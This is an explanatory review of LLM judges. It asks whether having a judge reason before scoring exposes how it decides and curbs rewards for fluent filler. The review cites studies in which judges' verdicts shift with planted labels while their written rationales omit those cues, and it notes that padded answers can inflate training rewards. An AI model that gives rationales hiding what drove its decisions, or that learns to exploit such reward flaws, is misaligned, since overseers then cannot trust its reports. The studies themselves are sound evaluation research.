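# Does Reasoning Before Scoring Reveal How LLM Judges Decide, and Does It Stop Them Rewarding Fluent Filler?

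## How a language model judge scores an answer, and why it is asked to reason first

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. An LLM that answers questions in a chatbot can also grade other models' answers, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". A judge is a language model that scores an answer or chooses the better of two.

Language model judges are used to grade open-ended answers, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii, where many different responses would be good. Software can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, and older metrics count the words a text shares with a reference text, but neither method works well for such a post. Human graders can handle it, but they are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) put 80 open-ended questions, including the Hawaii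 one, into a benchmark called MT-Bench and had GPT-4 and other models grade the answers. They named two advantages of this method, scale and "explainability". The second means that the judge gives an explanation along with the score, so a reader can supposedly see where the score came from.

### What a judge receives and returns

A judge's prompt contains instructions, a question, and one or two answers. In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out drawbacks to both. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs per question and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise judging avoids this, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores may shift when the judge model changes.

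Some prompts also include a reference answer, which helps with mathematics, where the judge may not know the right result. Others include a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet.

The default MT-Bench prompts list six things for the judge to consider, including depth and level of detail. The pairwise prompt, unlike the pointwise one, also tells the judge not to let length influence the evaluation. The pairwise judge therefore has to reward detail while disregarding length. This is difficult when an answer contains filler, meaning fluent text that adds no information relevant to the question, because filler can look like detail.

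The judge returns a verdict (the score or the choice) and often a rationale, the text explaining the verdict. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier survey to distinguish three uses for this output: measuring how well models perform, improving models, and producing or labelling data. Benchmarks turn the verdicts into averages and rankings, while training uses them as rewards, the numbers that a reinforcement-learning algorithm is designed to increase.

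Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, set out how this conversion works for questions without a single right answer. A rubric pairs each criterion $c_k$ with a weight $w_k$. The judge gives a verdict $z_k$, True or False, on each criterion, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{I}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the right mechanism, 3 for mentioning an important exception, and −2 for a false statement. An answer that names the mechanism and does nothing else gets 5/8, or 0.625. The algorithm then compares several answers to the same question and makes the model more likely to write the ones with the higher rewards. A judge that overpays for filler therefore does more harm in training than on a leaderboard,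 since the trained model can learn to supply it.

### Score-only, score-first and reasoning-first

Take the question "Why do road crews put salt on ice?" and the answer "Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so the ice melts even when the air is a few degrees below 0 °C." Now someone pads the answer, which means adding filler and leaving the content unchanged:

> Icy roads are an important safety concern in many parts of the world, and there are several factors to consider. Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so the ice melts even when the air is a few degrees below 0 °C. Overall, understanding the role of salt helps us appreciate the many ways in which communities deal with winter.

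A pointwise judge can grade this padded answer in three formats. In the invented examples below, every prompt starts with "Judge how well this answer responds to the question", followed by the question and the answer, and only the closing instruction differs.

| Format | Closing instruction | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Score-only | Give a rating from 1 to 10. Write only the number. | 8 |
| Score-first | Give a rating from 1 to 10, then explain it. | Rating: 8. The answer is correct and thorough. |
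| Reasoning-first | Explain what is good and bad about the answer, then give a rating from 1 to 10. | The answer is correct and thorough. Rating: 8. |

All three are used in practice. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, includes one judge that only names the answer it prefers and another, from the Arena-Hard benchmark, that writes its own answer to the question, analyses both candidates, and then gives a verdict. Zhang and colleagues describe reasoning-first judging, one criterion at a time, as a common setup for rubrics. In their template, the judge fills in an explanation field and then a True or False field, so swapping the two fields would turn it into a score-first judge.

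### Why the order matters

Swapping two fields looks trivial, but it changes what can cause what. A language model generates text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written, never on later ones. Write $a$ for the answer under judgement, with the question and instructions held fixed, $r$ for the rationale and $s$ for the score. A score-first judge works in this order:

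$$s \sim p(s \mid a), \quad \text{then} \quad r \sim p(r \mid a, s)$$

When a judge gives its score before its rationale, the rationale cannot have caused the score. If the output is cut off right after the number, it looks just like score-only output, as Chiang and Lee (2023) point out in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*. The instruction to explain can still affect the score, because it appears in the prompt, before the score. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model given this instruction tends towards ratings that are easier to explain. Score-first and score-only prompts can therefore produce different scores, even though the explanation affects neither score.

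An explanation written after the score may still be accurate, just as a person who decides first and explains afterwards may explain correctly. The order shows only that the written explanation did not influence the score.

A reasoning-first judge reverses the steps:

$$r \sim p(r \mid a), \quad \text{then} \quad s \sim p(s \mid a, r)$$

The rationale can now influence the score. But $a$ still appears on the right-hand side of the second step, so the judge has the whole answer available when it produces the score. Nothing in the format forces the score to follow from the rationale.

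Many newer models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long reasoning trace before their output. A judge in this mode may produce "Rating: 8" as its first visible words after pages of reasoning that the user never sees. This can happen by default, without anyone choosing it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had its LLM judges return a verdict and an explanation, and its main runs left the amount of reasoning at each vendor's default, which was medium for two of the models and undocumented for a third on the service that hosted it. The argument from order still holds, but it applies to everything the model wrote, including the trace, so a judge that appears to score first may have reasoned first.

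### Three ways a rationale can relate to a score

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. A judge's rationale is faithful if it states the factors that produced the verdict.

The reasoning-first output for the padded salt answer was "The answer is correct and thorough. Rating: 8." At least three different processes could have produced it.

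**The rationale determines the score and gives the real reason for it.** The judge writes "thorough" because the answer gives the mechanism and a rough temperature range, and that observation leads it to give an 8. If the filler is deleted, the judge still writes "thorough" and gives an 8.

**The rationale has little or no effect on the score.** The answer alone determines the score before the judge writes anything, so $p(s \mid a, r)$, the probability of score $s$ given answer $a$ and rationale $r$, is about the same whatever $r$ contains. If the judge gave an answer an 8, it would still give it an 8 after its rationale was replaced with one calling the answer shallow. The rationale therefore doesn't help us find out whether the score was due to the answer's correctness or its length.

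**The rationale affects the score, but the answer's length biases the rationale.** Replacing the rationale with a harsher one lowers the score, so the judge does use it. But when the filler is deleted from the answer, the judge writes "correct but brief" and gives a 6 instead of an 8. The extra length led the judge to write "thorough", and that word led to the 8, but the rationale for the 8 never mentions length.

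Some invented numbers show how the tilt works. Suppose this judge only ever writes one of two rationales, "thorough", which always leads to an 8, or "brief", which always leads to a 6. For the plain answer it writes "thorough" 20% of the time, and for the padded one 70%. The plain answer then averages 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.4, and the padded answer 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4. Filler has bought a full point, although the score depends on nothing but the rationale. The general formula is

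$$p(s \mid a) = \sum_r p(r \mid a)\, p(s \mid a, r)$$

and the padding acts entirely on the first factor, $p(r \mid a)$. An experimenter who edited rationales and watched the score would be testing only the second factor. The score would follow the edits perfectly, and it would be easy to conclude, wrongly, that the rationale had disclosed everything. Whether a judge uses its rationale and whether the rationale is honest about its sources are separate properties.

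In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in more general terms, splitting faithfulness into four requirements. The steps must matter to the conclusion (causal relevance), the conclusion must depend on the reasoning (causal dependence), the reasoning must disclose every critical cause (completeness), and it should follow proper standards of inference (soundness, which they treat less strictly because a model can reason badly and report it accurately). Decoration fails causal dependence, while a tilted rationale can meet that requirement and still fail completeness.

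*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a written explanation compresses the underlying process, so it is unreasonable to expect it to list every influence. On this view, a rationale that omits something in the prompt that swayed the model, as the tilted one does, may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is a fair point about small influences, and Barez and colleagues ask only for the causally important computations, not all of them. It seems less persuasive when the missing influence is worth a whole point out of ten. Either way, a person who reads "thorough" does not learn that two empty sentences raised the score.

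In one MT-Bench example, a padded answer to a question about the central dogma of molecular biology listed transcription and translation twice, the second time in different words. Zheng and colleagues print the rationales of two judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, that preferred it to a shorter answer. Both rationales treat the rewording as a merit, one because it makes the answer "more comprehensive" and the other because it makes it "fuller and more insightful." Claude-v1's rationale also credits the padded answer with naming the person who coined the term. The shorter answer contains the same sentence naming him, so this cannot be a reason to prefer either. The text alone does not show whether these rationales influenced the judges' choices.

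Reading a judge's explanation more carefully would not settle whether it is faithful to how the judge reached its score. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that people who rate an explanation measure its plausibility, because if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at a group of studies on judges that explain their scores, which is said to make judging more transparent, and report that none had examined whether the explanations were faithful. Experiments can test faithfulness better than reading can, but they are also indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and calls this an open validation problem.

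### Where the practice came from

In 2023, researchers developed methods that ask a language model judge to reason before it scores an answer. They adapted chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. That technique was already popular for mathematics and logic puzzles.

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), first posted in March 2023, is an early and much-cited paper describing a judge with "chain-of-thoughts", which is a list of evaluation steps (read the article, compare the summary with it, assign a score). The model writes this list once from the criteria, and the list then becomes part of the prompt. For each answer, the judge fills in a form marked "scores ONLY". G-Eval is therefore a score-only judge by the definitions above, and less of a precedent for reasoning before scoring than its reputation suggests. Liu and colleagues suggested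 that the steps could help to explain the results, but they could at most explain the procedure, since they are the same for every answer.

The MT-Bench prompts followed in June, and they do ask for reasoning first. The judge gives a short explanation, then its verdict in a fixed format. In a variant for mathematics, the judge solves the problem before comparing the answers. The same year, researchers who were worried that judges favour an answer for its position in the prompt proposed having the judge write several pieces of evidence before assigning any rating. By October, Chiang and Lee were advising people always to ask for an explanation or analysis, though they did not favour placing it before or after the rating.

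People claim two benefits for having a judge reason before scoring. The first is that the rationale shows why the answer got its score. The second is that it reduces verbosity bias, the tendency of judges to prefer a longer answer even when the extra length adds nothing. If a judge has to list what an answer contains before scoring it, filler should add nothing to the list.

The claim that reasoning reveals how a judge decides is separate from the claim that it stops the judge rewarding filler. The two are easy to confuse because a judge that reasons carefully and reports its reasons accurately would satisfy both. But a judge that writes "I gave two extra points for length" could be describing its decision accurately and still be biased toward longer answers. A judge that outputs only a score could give no credit for filler without explaining its scores.

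## Judges compared with and without reasoning on benchmarks

The simplest way to test whether reasoning helps a judge is to run the same model on the same answers with and without reasoning, and see which version agrees more with human labels or an answer key. Researchers have done this since 2023, with results that seem to conflict. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how they extracted the judge's score and what they counted as reasoning.

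### Early experiments on explaining and on order

Chiang and Lee used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to rate news summaries from the SummEval dataset and conversational replies from the Topical-Chat dataset, all of which people had already rated. Each dataset covers four qualities, such as coherence. For each quality, they calculated the correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no linear relationship. The last column below averages the eight correlations.

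| Prompt | Coherence of summaries | Groundedness of replies | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only | 0.344 | 0.358 | 0.39 |
| Unrestricted | 0.460 | 0.563 | 0.49 |
| Score-first | 0.557 | 0.580 | 0.52 |
| Reasoning-first | 0.635 | 0.725 | 0.56 |

The unrestricted prompt asked for a rating without restricting the form of the reply. ChatGPT still mostly replied with a bare number, as it did under the score-only prompt, but the numbers matched human ratings better. The score-first prompt did better still, although the explanation came too late to affect the rating. So about three quarters of the average gain from score-only to reasoning-first required no reasoning before the score. Only the remaining gain, from 0.52 to 0.56, could be due to the reasoning, and Chiang and Lee did not consider either order significantly better. A study that compares only reasoning-first with score-only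 prompts cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the prompt's wording.

*LLM as a Scorer* (2024) tested whether scores change when models give their reasons before or after the score. Several models scored 25 sets of model-written dialogues with problems such as repetition and contradiction. Scores were generally higher when the reasons came first. In one output format, GPT-4 averaged 5.34 with reasons first and 3.26 with the score first, although it gave similar reasons both times. The experiment doesn't show which order was more accurate. But since similar reasons accompanied average scores about two points apart, a rationale may not reveal why an answer got its score.

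### How one rationale hides a judge's uncertainty

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), a larger comparison, found that reasoning often made judges worse. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a judge about to write its score might put 55% on "4" and 45% on "5". The usual practice is to take the mode, which is the most probable score. Wang and colleagues also tried the mean, which weights each score by its probability.

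One study tested four judges on MT-Bench and on RewardBench, a set of questions that each have two answers, with the better one labeled. The judges gave verdicts with and without first writing a brief explanation. They scored answers one at a time, scored two answers seen together, or simply chose between two. The mean of a judge's score distribution consistently worked better than the mode. Writing an explanation first often made judges perform worse when they gave scores. It mostly helped when they chose between two answers, but not for GPT-4o on RewardBench.

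Wang and colleagues' proposed explanation is that reasoning sharpens the judge's probability distribution over the possible scores. Their analysis shows that reasoning can collapse the spread of this distribution. For example, once the judge has written "the answer is correct but shallow", nearly all the probability moves to the score that fits those words, even if it was divided among several scores before.

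A small invented example shows why the lost spread matters. Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B, and that a score-only judge has these probabilities:

| | Score 4 | Score 5 | Mean | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.55 | 0.45 | 4.45 | 4 |
| Answer B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.20 | 4 |

The means correctly put A ahead. But if the judge wrote a rationale before scoring each answer, and both rationales led it to put all its probability on 4, both means would be 4.00 and the answers would tie. Writing the rationales would lose the information that favoured A. Taking the score-only judge's most probable score for each answer would also produce a tie, so skipping the reasoning helps here only if someone uses the full probabilities.

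The formula from the previous section, which adds up the scores over all the rationales a judge might write, helps to show where the uncertainty goes. By a standard result in probability, the variance of a reasoning-first judge's score has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s \mid a) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid a, r)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid a, r]\big)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the score that remains once the judge has written a particular rationale. The second is the variation in the average score from one rationale to another. An experimenter who reads the score probabilities after a single rationale can see only the first term. Measuring the second requires several rationales for the same answer.

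Suppose that in the example each rationale fully determines the score, and that 45% of rationales for A and 20% of those for B lead to a 5. With one sampled rationale per answer, the judge ranks A first with probability 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36, ranks B first with probability 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.11, and otherwise gives a tie. If it writes 20 rationales for each answer and averages the scores, it ranks A first about 94% of the time.

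This partly reconciles the study with Chiang and Lee's, which sampled 20 outputs for each text and averaged the ratings, so their reasoning-first judge kept the variation that a single rationale discards. Two other papers support using more than one verdict. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that averaging sampled scores agreed with people better than taking the single most likely output. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* runs a judge in thinking mode repeatedly and uses the full pattern of votes, since a narrow majority means something different from a unanimous one. The drawback is that the judge must write many rationales, whereas a score-only judge gives its whole distribution in one short call if the model's supplier makes the probabilities available.

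It also makes sense that reasoning did better when the judge only had to choose between two answers. If a judge leans 70% towards A and its rationale pushes this to 99%, it still chooses A, so the loss of spread doesn't affect the result. Any improvement from comparing the answers in writing is then a net benefit.

The main limitation is that Wang and colleagues used one prompt per setting and asked for a brief explanation. Their results provide little evidence about a model that is trained to reason and writes pages before it decides.

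### Judges in thinking mode

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open Qwen3 models as judges on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, with thinking mode on and off. It measured how often each judge chose the answer that the label favoured.

| Judge | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 8.3 |
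| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 5.7 |

Even with thinking off, the judge's prompt asked for "a short explanation" before the verdict, so the table compares short prompted reasoning with long trained reasoning. A long trace could help even if a short rationale is useless or harmful, as it was in many of Wang and colleagues' comparisons.

The gains from thinking were largest in mathematics and coding. They were small on safety and knowledge questions, where thinking sometimes lowered accuracy. In one published case, the question was how many factors of 7 there are in the numbers up to 50. The answer is eight, because 49 contributes two. With thinking off, the judge preferred an answer that had miscounted the 49, and its rationale praised that answer's more detailed explanations. With thinking on, the judge calculated 7 + 1 = 8, found the mistake and chose the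 other answer. Reasoning stopped the judge from rewarding style, but in this case it had a calculation it could check.

In another case, however, the judge was right with thinking off and wrong with thinking on. The medical question was about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. With thinking on, the judge wrote a longer argument and chose the wrong option, and there was no calculation that could have exposed the error.

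If reasoning helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system that uses it selectively should be able to beat one that always reasons. *Reasoning Is Not Free* reports this result for a pair of 8-billion-parameter models based on Llama. The ordinary model was right 67.3% of the time, and a version trained to reason was right 79.9% of the time. A small program that learned when to call the reasoning version reached 80.9% while using about 30% fewer tokens than reasoning every time. Asking the judge whether it needed to reason was useless, because the Qwen3 judges answered yes for more than 99% of the questions.

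Reasoning also helps on some questions that involve no calculation. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark of legal answers, found that thinking usually improved a judge's accuracy. It suggests that deliberation helps the judge avoid "being misled by surface fluency". That may be right, but overall accuracy can't confirm it, because accuracy would also improve if the judge only got better at spotting legal errors and still rewarded fluent filler when both answers were legally sound.

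Large gains from extra thinking seem less likely with current models, at least on easy judging tasks. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, mark 600 answers to very hard questions as correct or incorrect. Average accuracy was 96.5%. Lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither accuracy nor leniency, which they define as the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepted a wrong answer.

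There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. The judges had the verified answer in front of them, so they mostly had to match responses against it. The study also took many of its labels from the judges. All 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed on 429 of the 600 answers, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated that agreement as the truth, so no judge could be marked wrong on those answers. A difference between low and medium effort could only show up in the other 171. Finally, low effort still involves reasoning, so the result is about how much a judge should reason and doesn't show whether it should reason at all.

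Thinking "on" and "off" don't mean the same thing for every model. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) switched thinking on in five models that were judging moral scenarios. The average length of the reasoning ranged from 33 tokens per call for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Claude's average is a sentence or two, closer in length to the short rationales of 2023 than to Qwen3.5's reasoning.

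### Grading mathematics

*Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) found that whether reasoning helps a judge grade mathematical proofs depends on how the judge reasons. The study used two sets of human-graded competition solutions, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. When judges reasoned without a prescribed structure, their grades often became less consistent, and agreement with the human grades did not change significantly. When the prompt structured the reasoning, agreement recovered and often rose above that of a judge that gave no reasoning. The pattern was strongest in models built for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1.

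Free reasoning of this kind is common practice. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced IMO-GradingBench, prompted the judge to analyse the solution carefully, write out the analysis and then give a grade, with no further guidance.

A fixed structure plausibly helps by making the rationales more alike, which shrinks the second term of the variance formula. Without one, a judge may write about a gap in step three on one run and the elegance of the approach on the next, and the grade changes with the rationale. However, more similar rationales give more similar grades whether or not the grades are right, so the rise in agreement with human graders is the more important finding.

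The best method in *Rethinking LLM Judges* had the judge explicitly compare the student's solution with a reference answer in a single pass. It ranked in the top three for all five models tested and first for three. More elaborate procedures, including G-Eval and a debate between models, consistently did worse than simpler ones. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) also suggests that references help. On the 1,000 graded proofs in IMO-GradingBench, cheap judges that had a reference solution were as accurate as the strongest models at deciding whether a proof passed. The paper explains that the reference supplies work the judge would otherwise have to do. This would also explain why extra effort made no difference to Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges.

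More structure does not always improve grading. RAND, a research organisation, tested several methods of automated grading and found that a single rubric did best, while splitting the task into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler approaches. *Mixture of Graders* (2026) compared 13 strategies for grading mathematics. Comparison with a reference was again the best default, but in 76% of problems another strategy did better in hindsight. Part of that figure must be luck, since one of the other 12 strategies will often come closest to the human grade by chance. But a model trained to choose a strategy using only the problem and the reference cut squared error by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed strategy, so which strategy will work best is partly predictable.

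### When there is less for reasoning to add

A reference answer can make reasoning less useful, and detailed criteria seem to do the same. With GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B as judges, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* found that reasoning brought diminishing returns once the prompt described what each score meant. Whoever wrote those descriptions had already done part of the judge's thinking. Reasoning had more room to help in Chiang and Lee's study, where the qualities had only short definitions and the judge was weaker.

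The strength of the judge also matters, although the evidence is less clear. The smallest Qwen3 judge gained most from thinking, but the 8B model gained more than the 4B. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how consistent a range of judges' verdicts were when the explanation was removed. On easy comparisons, almost all the judges became less consistent. On hard ones, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent (a 52% degradation), while some of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved.

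*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) likewise found that detailed instructions made scores for chat replies more stable when the wording of the prompt changed, and that adding reasoning made them more stable still. Free reasoning about proofs had the opposite effect. One difference is that a judge can go wrong in many more places in a proof, and misreading a single step can change the grade. But consistency is a weak test of a judge, since one that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

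The studies support having a judge reason before scoring when the answer contains something to check, the judge has no reference answer, and it either must choose between two answers or can average over several rationales. Long reasoning from judges trained to reason has the better record in these cases. The evidence for reasoning is weakest when the judge writes a brief rationale and then gives an open-ended answer a single score, as in the pointwise MT-Bench prompt.

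### What agreement with labels leaves out

None of these experiments tests whether a rationale is faithful. A judge whose accuracy rises from 82% to 88% may have written down its real reasons, or it may have used the extra text in a way the text doesn't reveal.

Agreement with human labels is also an uncertain measure of whether a judge rewards filler, because the people who supply the labels may favour longer answers. Suppose each of 100 pairs contains two equally good answers, one of them padded, and human raters pick the padded one in 60 pairs. A judge that always picks the longer answer agrees with the raters on 60 pairs, while one that ignores length and guesses agrees on about 50. The biased judge therefore scores higher on this benchmark, and a prompt that removed its bias would appear to make it worse.

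Labels based on an answer key, as in JudgeBench, avoid this problem because a padded wrong answer is still wrong. But each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, so a judge can do well by finding the error. The benchmark doesn't show how the same judge would choose between two correct answers, one of which is padded with filler.

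## Experiments that plant a cue and check whether the judge mentions it

To find out whether a rationale leaves out something that influenced the verdict, an experimenter has to know what influenced it. The easiest way is to plant a cue, which is a detail unrelated to quality, such as a label giving an answer's supposed date.

A judge compares two answers to the question about salt on icy roads. In the first run, the prompt gives 2025 as the date of answer 1 and 1950 as the date of answer 2. The second run swaps the dates and keeps everything else the same. A judge that ignores dates makes the same choice both times. If the judge picks answer 1 in the first run and answer 2 in the second, the dates changed its verdict. The experimenter repeats this over many pairs, measures how much the verdicts shift, and reads the judge's rationales. The share of rationales that mention the cue, in this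 case the dates, is the acknowledgment rate.

If the verdicts change with the dates but the rationales discuss only clarity and accuracy, the rationales are not faithful. Researchers can establish this without looking inside the model. The test works only when the dates change the verdict, because otherwise there is no influence for the rationale to mention.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted cues that pushed models towards a particular answer, such as worked examples whose correct option was always (A). The models often gave that answer, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the cue.

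### Six judges and six kinds of label

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), a workshop paper, applied the method to judges. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better text in each pair and gave a brief reason. The texts were 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of questions and long answers from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five", and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72 of the 100 pairs when that answer was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and in 42 when the labels were swapped. This 30-point difference is the verdict shift. Gemini's was 16 points. None of the reasons either model gave mentioned a label.

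Subtracting one rate from the other removes any general preference for the first position. GPT-4o chose the first story in 77 pairs when it was labelled 2025 and in 61 when it was labelled 1950. It favoured the first story either way, and only the 16-point difference is due to the dates. But the published tables have no unlabelled baseline, so we can't tell from them whether the 2025 label raised the rate or the 1950 label lowered it.

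In February 2026, a larger study by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, *The Judge Who Never Admits*, used the same two datasets, again with 100 pairs from each, and six judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B. It tested six types of label: the text's source (human, expert, language model or unknown), its date, and its author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows some contrasting results. A positive shift means the judge favoured the first of the two labels.

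| Judge | Texts | Labels | Verdict shift (points) | Acknowledgment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ELI5 | 2025 / 1950 | 30 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | ELI5 | 2025 / 1950 | 37 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | 2025 / 1950 | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | LitBench | 2025 / 1950 | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | LitBench | 2025 / 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | LitBench | educated / uneducated | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | LitBench | human / language model | 45 | 1.5% |
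| Claude 3 Haiku | LitBench | old / young author | 29 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ELI5 | Black / white author | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | Black / white author | −3 | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku's 71 points mean that it preferred whichever story had the 2025 label in at least 71 of 100 pairs, yet its reasons never mentioned a date. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in more than half of its ELI5 rationales, but its verdicts still moved about as much as GPT-4o's, so acknowledging a cue evidently doesn't mean resisting it.

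Across all the labels, the verdicts moved more on stories than on factual answers (an average of 23 points against 18), but the acknowledgment rate was lower (2% against 10%). Perhaps judges mention a cue when it sounds like a respectable reason for a verdict. An answer's date can matter for a factual question, since an explanation from 1950 may be outdated, but it is a strange reason to prefer a story. An earlier benchmark, *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), fits this idea. Its judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, but their explanations didn't reveal the effect of being told that an answer was a refined version.

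The ethnicity labels fit it less well. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 46% of its ELI5 rationales and Gemma in 25%, although neither showed any consistent preference. A mention of a label is therefore not good evidence that the label influenced the verdict. The gender labels produced no consistent preference, with shifts from −6 to +4 points across the six judges and two datasets, and no rationale mentioned gender.

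That null result is weaker than it looks because the sample was small. If rewording the labels flipped ten verdicts in 100, each in a random direction, the shift would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2 points. Chance alone would then produce roughly the observed spread of −6 to +4, which could hide a real effect of 3 points. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found effects of about that size by using far more cases. It had seven models decide which job applicants to interview, based on 1,336 pairings of a résumé and a job description, and several models favoured women by around 3 to 5 points, usually without citing gender. Hiring is a different task from judging answers, but 100 pairs would have been too few to detect this effect. The same problem affects some of the smaller positive results in Marioriyad and colleagues' study, such as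 GPT-4o's 4-point preference for "language model" over "unknown source".

### What the shift rate measures

Both papers define the verdict shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip when the labels swap. Their tables give something else, the difference between two selection rates. Write $n_+$ for the share of pairs in which the judge's choice follows the favoured label from one answer to the other, and $n_-$ for the share in which it follows the other label. Then

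$$\text{share of flips} = n_+ + n_-, \qquad \text{tabulated shift} = n_+ - n_-$$

The two agree only if every flip goes the same way. GPT-4o's 30-point shift on ELI5 could mean that 30 choices followed the 2025 label and none followed the 1950 label. But its selection rates of 72% and 42% also fit 58 choices following the 2025 label and 28 following the 1950 label, a total of 86 flips. The large shifts in the table are therefore minimum estimates of how many verdicts the labels changed. The near-zero shifts show only that the judge had no consistent preference, and the labels may still have changed individual verdicts.

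A difference in rates does have the advantage that random flips, which can be common, tend to cancel out. When Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent judges an identical prompt twice, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9.3% of its verdicts on one set of questions and GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.8%. A plain count of flips would include these changes in the cue's effect, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract the flips seen on repetition from the flips seen with the cue.

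The acknowledgment rate also needs careful interpretation, because Marioriyad and colleagues calculate it over all rationales, including those for verdicts the label didn't affect. If a label changes 30 verdicts in 100 and the judge mentions it in all 30 of those rationales, the acknowledgment rate can still be as low as 30%. Conversely, Qwen3-235B's 57% could come largely from pairs where the date made no difference. A rate of zero doesn't have this problem, because it means the judge never mentioned the cue, even when the cue changed the verdict.

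Arcuschin and colleagues avoid it by checking only the cases in which the decision flipped. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed loan applications, and the planted cue was a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. In a published example, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other, though each explanation is plausible if read alone.

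### The judges chose before they explained

The main weakness of both Marioriyad papers, as evidence about reasoning before scoring, is the output format. The prompt asks for a small structured record with two fields, first "selected_response" and then "reason". These are score-first judges, so their reasons cannot have affected their choices. The 2026 paper refers to these reasons as the judge's chain of thought, which is misleading. (Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the 2025 paper, is a possible exception. It has a thinking mode, and the paper doesn't give the setting.)

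The papers establish that explanations written after a verdict can leave out a cue that moved it by 30 or even 70 points. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such explanations to audit a judge. A reasoning-first judge might do better. If it wrote "answer 1 is more recent" before choosing, the mention would come while the date was affecting its choice. But it might do no better, since a date could tilt a rationale that never mentions it, as filler did in the salt example. The score-first format can't distinguish these possibilities.

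The judges are also old. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku date from 2024, and none of the six is close to the strongest models of late 2026.

### Judges that reason before the verdict

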